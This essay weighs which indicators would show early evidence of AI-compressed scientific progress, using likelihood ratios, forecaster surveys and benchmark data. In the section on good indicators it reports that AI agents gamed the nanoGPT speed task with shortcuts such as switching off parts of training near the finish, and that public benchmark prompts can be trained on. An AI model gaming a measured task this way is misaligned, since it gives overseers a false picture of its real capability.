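The essay's writer, himself a sceptic, thinks that the arguments on both sides are weak and that people are right not to change their views much. Their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Suppose both groups see a finding that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The forecasters should raise their estimate of the probability of explosive growth from 2.5 to 7 percent, and the experts should raise theirs from 25 to 50 percent. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, yet they would be further apart in percentage points than before. After four such independent findings,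 they would be at 68 and 96 percent, and most of the practical disagreement would be gone. The results in mathematics might count as one such finding, but four theorems from the same company in the same month wouldn't be four independent findings.

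## What would count as an early sign of compressed progress

How much a finding should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if a large acceleration is coming than if it isn't. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*, and it turns an old judgement into a new one by a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that compressed progress will begin by 2030. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She then sees a sign that is three times as likely to appear if compressed progress is coming by then as it is otherwise. Her odds triple to 0.75, which makes her probability 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43 percent. That is more than double her starting estimate, but she should still think compressed progress probably won't begin by 2030.

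If both sides thought the finding equally likely, the ratio is 1 and neither should change their view, however impressive the result. For example, in a small survey from August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in forecasting AI and ten *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

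METR then asked the superforecasters and experts to suppose that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Neither group thought this would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027. When they supposed instead that AI did better than researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median hardly moved, from 20 to 20.5 percent, but it rose above 50 percent, a ratio of at least 4, when they supposed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. With 18 participants these ratios are very rough, but they show how differently two groups can weigh the same evidence.

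### Why more theorems would settle less and less

The results in mathematics surprised many people, so they should have changed those people's views. More results like these would now change views much less, because the main alternative to a broad acceleration is now that AI speeds up fields where results are easy to verify and changes other fields little, rather than that AI can't make discoveries.

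Suppose someone in early 2026 gave a 20 percent chance to a broad acceleration across science, 30 percent to one confined to fields where results are easy to verify, and 50 percent to no large acceleration. Suppose she also thought a wave of proofs like the autumn's had a 60 percent chance of happening if either kind of acceleration was coming, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. After the wave, her probability of a broad acceleration should rise to 34 percent, and her probability of a confined one to 51 percent. A second wave would raise the probability of a broad acceleration only to 39 percent. Further waves could never raise it past 40 percent, because they are equally likely under either kind of acceleration and so leave the 20-to-30 ratio between the two unchanged.

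These numbers are invented, but the limit applies to anyone who takes the confined view seriously. Only evidence from fields where checking is slow or expensive can move them past it.

### What makes a good indicator

A useful indicator has a long baseline, because without one it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting change. METR (2026) recommended public record lists in April partly for this reason, since years of entries from many contributors show roughly how much human effort earlier progress took. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capabilities, one of its metrics, WeirdML V2, showed no speedup, unlike the others. But that metric had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

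The indicator should also respond quickly and give more weight to important results. Paper counts respond fairly quickly, but they count every paper equally. Stanford's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2026) counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. That count reflects how many scientists use AI or write about it, and it would rise whether or not they found anything important.

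People will also game any number that becomes famous. METR's chart of *time horizons*, the length of the longest software task an AI can complete, was probably the most discussed chart in AI in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the crucial part of the chart rested on 14 prompts whose topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. AI agents take shortcuts too. When METR had some work on nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly, they tried tricks such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

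Finally, an indicator should separate better research from higher spending. If a company spends ten times as much and makes twice as many discoveries, each discovery costs five times as much, so the increase in discoveries doesn't suggest that research has become easier.

Satisfying all of these conditions at once is hard. The quickest signs come from tests that a computer can score, which are also the easiest to train for and the least like medicine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes 14 measures for AI research and argues that no single one is enough. One is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, which tracks progress directly. Another is the share of research spending that goes on computing, which could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive.

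Most of these measures need data that only AI companies have. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It also concludes that the evidence is too thin to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

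### Seven signs, from earliest to latest

The table lists the candidate signs in the order they should appear. The delays are rough and are counted from when AI can do most of a researcher's cognitive work. The thresholds are judgement calls, set high enough that one good year or one famous result wouldn't reach them.

| Sign | Threshold | Delay | Likeliest false alarm | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
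| Whole research projects finished without human help | Agents match skilled researchers on half of a secret set of month-long projects | Months | Success only on tidy tasks that come with a score | Not met |
| Slope changes in algorithm records | Three of METR's six series that can still improve do so at twice their old rate for two years | 1–2 years | More contestants or more computing power | A big jump in matrix multiplication; no clear change in the other six by August |
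| Falling cost per discovery | Agents stay cheaper than people however large the budget, on several hard problems | About a year | Leaving out failed attempts | Low costs in mathematics; a limit of about $3,000 in METR's nanoGPT test |
| Important results in fields that need physical experiments | Six major new tools or findings in biology in two years, against about two now | 2–5 years | Untested proposals that companies announce as discoveries | No clear rise |
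| Shorter times from idea to tested product | Half of new drug projects reach phase 2 results within 5 years, if they get that far | 5–7 years | Counting only the projects that have finished | About 6 years for one AI-designed drug |
| Faster declines in the unit cost of technologies | The typical yearly decline doubles for three years across a fixed list | 3–10 years | Bigger factories, subsidies or cheaper materials | Unknown, since METR's series end in 2013 |
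| Rising TFP | Adjusted growth averages 2 percent for five years; compressed progress itself would need over 10 percent | 5–20 years | A boom in demand, or data that agencies later revise | −0.4 percent in the year to mid-2026 |

### Projects that agents finish alone

METR's time horizon comes closest to tracking the earliest sign over time. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, 80 percent of the time, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that length doubled every seven months, the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025, it would reach eight hours in early 2027 and a working month of 160 hours in the autumn of 2029.

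Even a time horizon of a month wouldn't meet the threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes what a newcomer with little background could do in that time, and that an experienced professional working on her own project gets far more done in eight hours than a newcomer would. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and security, and are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

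The better test is an open-ended project that somebody has to judge. In the autumn test, which used ideas from US national laboratories, none of the agents' 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so they were still some way from completing month-long projects.

Chan and colleagues suggest testing whether people still contribute by giving the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. As long as the mixed teams beat AI alone, people still add something. If AI alone did just as well on month-long projects, human attention would no longer limit that kind of research. The experiment would be expensive because it needs skilled researchers for months, and the result would depend a good deal on how skilled they were.

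### Records, and what each improvement costs

Some of METR's algorithm series are better indicators than others. The Hutter Prize, for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia, hasn't had a new record since October 2023, so a single entry could look like a break in the trend. In the contest to train an image classifier fastest on the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system set the newest acknowledged record by cutting the time about 23 percent, which METR doesn't consider outstanding by the contest's history. A later, faster claim hasn't been accepted, and there are doubts about whether it kept to the spirit of the rules.

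Chess is probably the cleanest of the seven. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year for more than a decade, so two years of gains at 100 points a year would be hard to dismiss. That would still only double the pace, far short of the tenfold increase that compressed progress requires.

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, which accounts for cost, something records leave out. Researchers plot how much an agent improves something as it spends more money, including the cost of its experiments, and draw the same curve for people. Agents usually do better on small budgets and then run out of improvements they can find. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

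METR measured AI agents' expenditure horizons on the nanoGPT contest to cut training time. Interviews with two of the most active contributors implied that each 1 percent cut took about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at about $2,500, using a rate of $150 an hour. It then gave agents more than $10,000 in total to improve on the record from March 2026. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the best expenditure horizon was around $3,000. By then, people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest, according to The Decoder.

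Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so a more economical set-up would have cut costs substantially. But METR thinks this probably wouldn't have improved the final result much. If so, the agents were limited by a lack of good ideas rather than money, and cheaper AI alone wouldn't speed up progress here.

The Decoder points out that the test left out the stronger models released that summer and covered only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for the first $3,000 of easy improvements and then takes over might beat either working alone. METR also can't tell whether AI companies had trained their models on this contest, which would make agents look better than they are on a fresh problem.

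The measure's natural threshold is the point at which agents find improvements more cheaply than people at every budget. The curves would then never cross, and there would be no horizon to report. METR says many definitions would count frontier AI research as automated if this were true across the field. Repeating the test with the models of late 2026, on several problems that no company has trained its models for, would be one of the most useful experiments to run now.

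### Signs that depend on laboratories and factories

AI can propose far more than anyone can test. Stanford HAI calls this gap a recurring theme across the sciences and notes that scientists won't pay to test a hypothesis without good reason to expect a result. Counting proposals or candidate molecules would therefore give a false sign of compressed progress almost every year.

Counting major new tools and techniques in biology would be a better test. Amodei thinks these appear about once a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce six or more in two years less than 2 percent of the time, while a tenfold acceleration should produce about 20. A panel would have to agree on what counts as major before the two years began, because people excited about AI are likely to count too many. Even a good panel would miss some, as biologists did for decades with CRISPR.

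Drug development has the best records for tested products, but average completion times can be misleadingly short when slow projects are still unfinished. If half of all projects take 4 years and half take 10, only the quick ones will have finished five years after they all begin, and the average will look like 4 years when it is really 7. Anyone measuring AI-designed drugs in 2026 faces this problem, because most of those projects began too recently for the slow ones to have finished. Researchers can correct for it by following every project that began in a given year and reporting the failures along with the successes.

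A drug takes about 9.5 years to get from the choice of target to the end of its phase 2 trial, based on the midpoints of the usual ranges. Rentosertib took about 6 years, which is roughly 1.6 times as fast, but it is a single drug that people write about because it did well.

Unit costs cover far more of the economy than drugs do. METR plots costs for a selection of the 66 technologies in a Santa Fe Institute database. These series give a good picture of the pace before AI, but they stop in 2013 and would need updating to show anything about AI. If the cost of a technology normally falls by 10 percent a year, twice the pace would mean a fall of 19 percent a year, and ten times the pace a fall of 65 percent. Costs also tend to fall as factories make more of something, so a building boom could make solar panel costs fall faster with no change in the underlying research.

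### What economists would expect to see in productivity

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of US growth from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for total factor productivity growth over the five years to 2030 was 1.2 percent a year. For a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and autonomous researchers can finish years of research in months or days, the economists expected 2 percent a year by 2030 and 2.5 percent by 2050.

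Even economists who assume roughly the AI that Amodei describes don't expect anything close to compressed progress in TFP. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. A rise to 2 percent would still be large. Karger and colleagues note that the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added about 0.65 points.

A five-year average of exactly 2 percent would still be weak evidence, because the data are so noisy. With the quarterly scatter of 3 points assumed earlier, that average would be only about twice as likely if the true rate were 2 percent as if it were 1.2 percent. Someone who had given the faster rate a 20 percent chance would raise that to 33 percent. An average of 6 percent would be much stronger evidence, because it is far above both ordinary growth and the economists' rapid scenario.

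### What forecasters predicted, and how they have done

The largest set of published forecasts comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy groups, along with superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement among experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

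The table gives median forecasts from three Forecasting Research Institute publications. *Wave 2* (2025) contains the forecasts about mathematics and drugs, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* contains the one about difficult programming problems. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises the April and May 2026 survey that produced the figures on task length and human-level AI.

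| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI progress triple in speed before 2029? | 20% | 8% | Open |
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Similar | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | A quarter said at least 60% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
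| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| When will that reach 8 hours? | 2030 | 2028 | Not by May |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved drugs | 5% in 2030, 25% in 2040 | 45% in 2040 | Too early |
| When will most of the panel agree that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if they ever do? | 2050 | 2047 | Open |

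The experts were too cautious about programming and mathematics, but their disagreement is more useful than their median forecast. A quarter of them gave at least a 50 percent chance of a Millennium Prize result by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less. The optimists thus considered the proof at least five times as likely, which is reason to trust their judgement of AI and mathematics a good deal more now. Five is probably a little too high, because some of the low forecasts reflected the prize's two-year waiting period rather than doubts about AI.

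Forecasters on Metaculus (2024) were somewhat more optimistic, even though their question is stricter. It asks when an AI working independently will solve one of these problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026, only 17 people had taken part. They gave a 26.5 percent chance of this happening before 2030, and their median date was December 2035. A proof from 2026 may not count for some time, because it must first be published.

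The misses are all in fields where computers can check the answers, so they don't show that the forecasts for drugs and TFP are too low by a similar amount. Epoch AI found its acceleration in capabilities in the same kind of field, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and much less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Someone who thinks hospitals and regulators limit the pace of change can therefore be badly wrong about theorems without having to change that view.

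Some of the forecasts would be weak evidence of compressed progress even if they came true. Experts expect the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI to rise from 3 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent in 2030, but people who doubt compressed progress can expect that too. The forecast for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040 has the same problem. If every company uses AI to look for molecules, all new drugs will count as "AI-discovered", even if they take as long as ever to arrive.

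The question about AI progress tripling in speed is much more demanding. It measures progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of methods, so doubling both quadruples it. For the answer to be yes, effective compute must grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two years. The two years must begin by January 2027 to end before 2029, so if no sharp rise is visible by the end of 2027, the answer will almost certainly be no.

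### What should lower confidence, and by when

If seeing a sign would raise someone's confidence that an acceleration is coming, not seeing it by a reasonable date must lower that confidence. The size of the drop depends on how likely the sign was to appear with and without a coming acceleration. Suppose a sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing in time if an acceleration is coming and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The chance of not seeing it is then 40 percent if an acceleration is coming and 90 percent otherwise. The likelihood ratio for its absence is 40 ÷ 90, or 0.44, which lowers a 20 percent probability of acceleration to 10 percent.

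The table applies this to the claim that compressed progress will begin by 2030. The probabilities in the middle columns are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. Every row starts again from 20 percent.

| Sign, and the date by which it should appear | Chance if compressed progress begins by 2030 | Chance otherwise | 20% becomes, if it appears | 20% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
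| Agents match researchers on month-long projects, end of 2029 | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Algorithm records improve twice as fast, end of 2030 | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Six major tools or findings in biology in two years, end of 2032 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Drugs reach phase 2 results in half the time, end of 2035 | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Unit costs fall twice as fast, end of 2035 | 50% | 15% | 45% | 13% |
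| TFP growth averages 2 percent for five years, end of 2037 | 50% | 20% | 38% | 14% |

The earliest sign would be AI agents that can finish projects alone. Compressed progress almost requires them, so their absence at the end of 2029 would be strong evidence against the claim. Their arrival would be much weaker evidence for it, because many sceptics also expect AI to keep improving quickly. A burst of laboratory results would be strong evidence for the claim, because few sceptics expect one. If there were no burst in 2032, the experiments could still be running late.

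The benefits of the surge in agent use at OpenAI should appear mainly in the models of 2027. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index returns to its old pace of 14 points a year in 2027, despite several times as much agent labour, the agents are probably adding less than their users think. A time horizon still below eight hours at the end of 2028 would be more surprising, because a trend of several years would have nearly stopped. If AI is still solving mostly old problems in mathematics at the end of 2027, and few posed in the previous year or two, the backlog explanation will be more plausible than it is today.

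These signs overlap as evidence, so it would be wrong to multiply them all together. Agents that can't finish month-long projects are also less likely to speed up algorithm records, so both signs could be missing for the same reason. Treating the two absences as independent would lower a 20 percent probability to about 2 percent. The missing projects alone would lower it to 5 percent, and the right answer is somewhere between the two.

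The dates also apply only to an acceleration that begins by 2030. Someone who sees none of these signs may reasonably predict a 2040 start instead, but that is a new claim. It should get a lower initial probability than it otherwise would, because the reasoning behind the earlier forecast has failed once.
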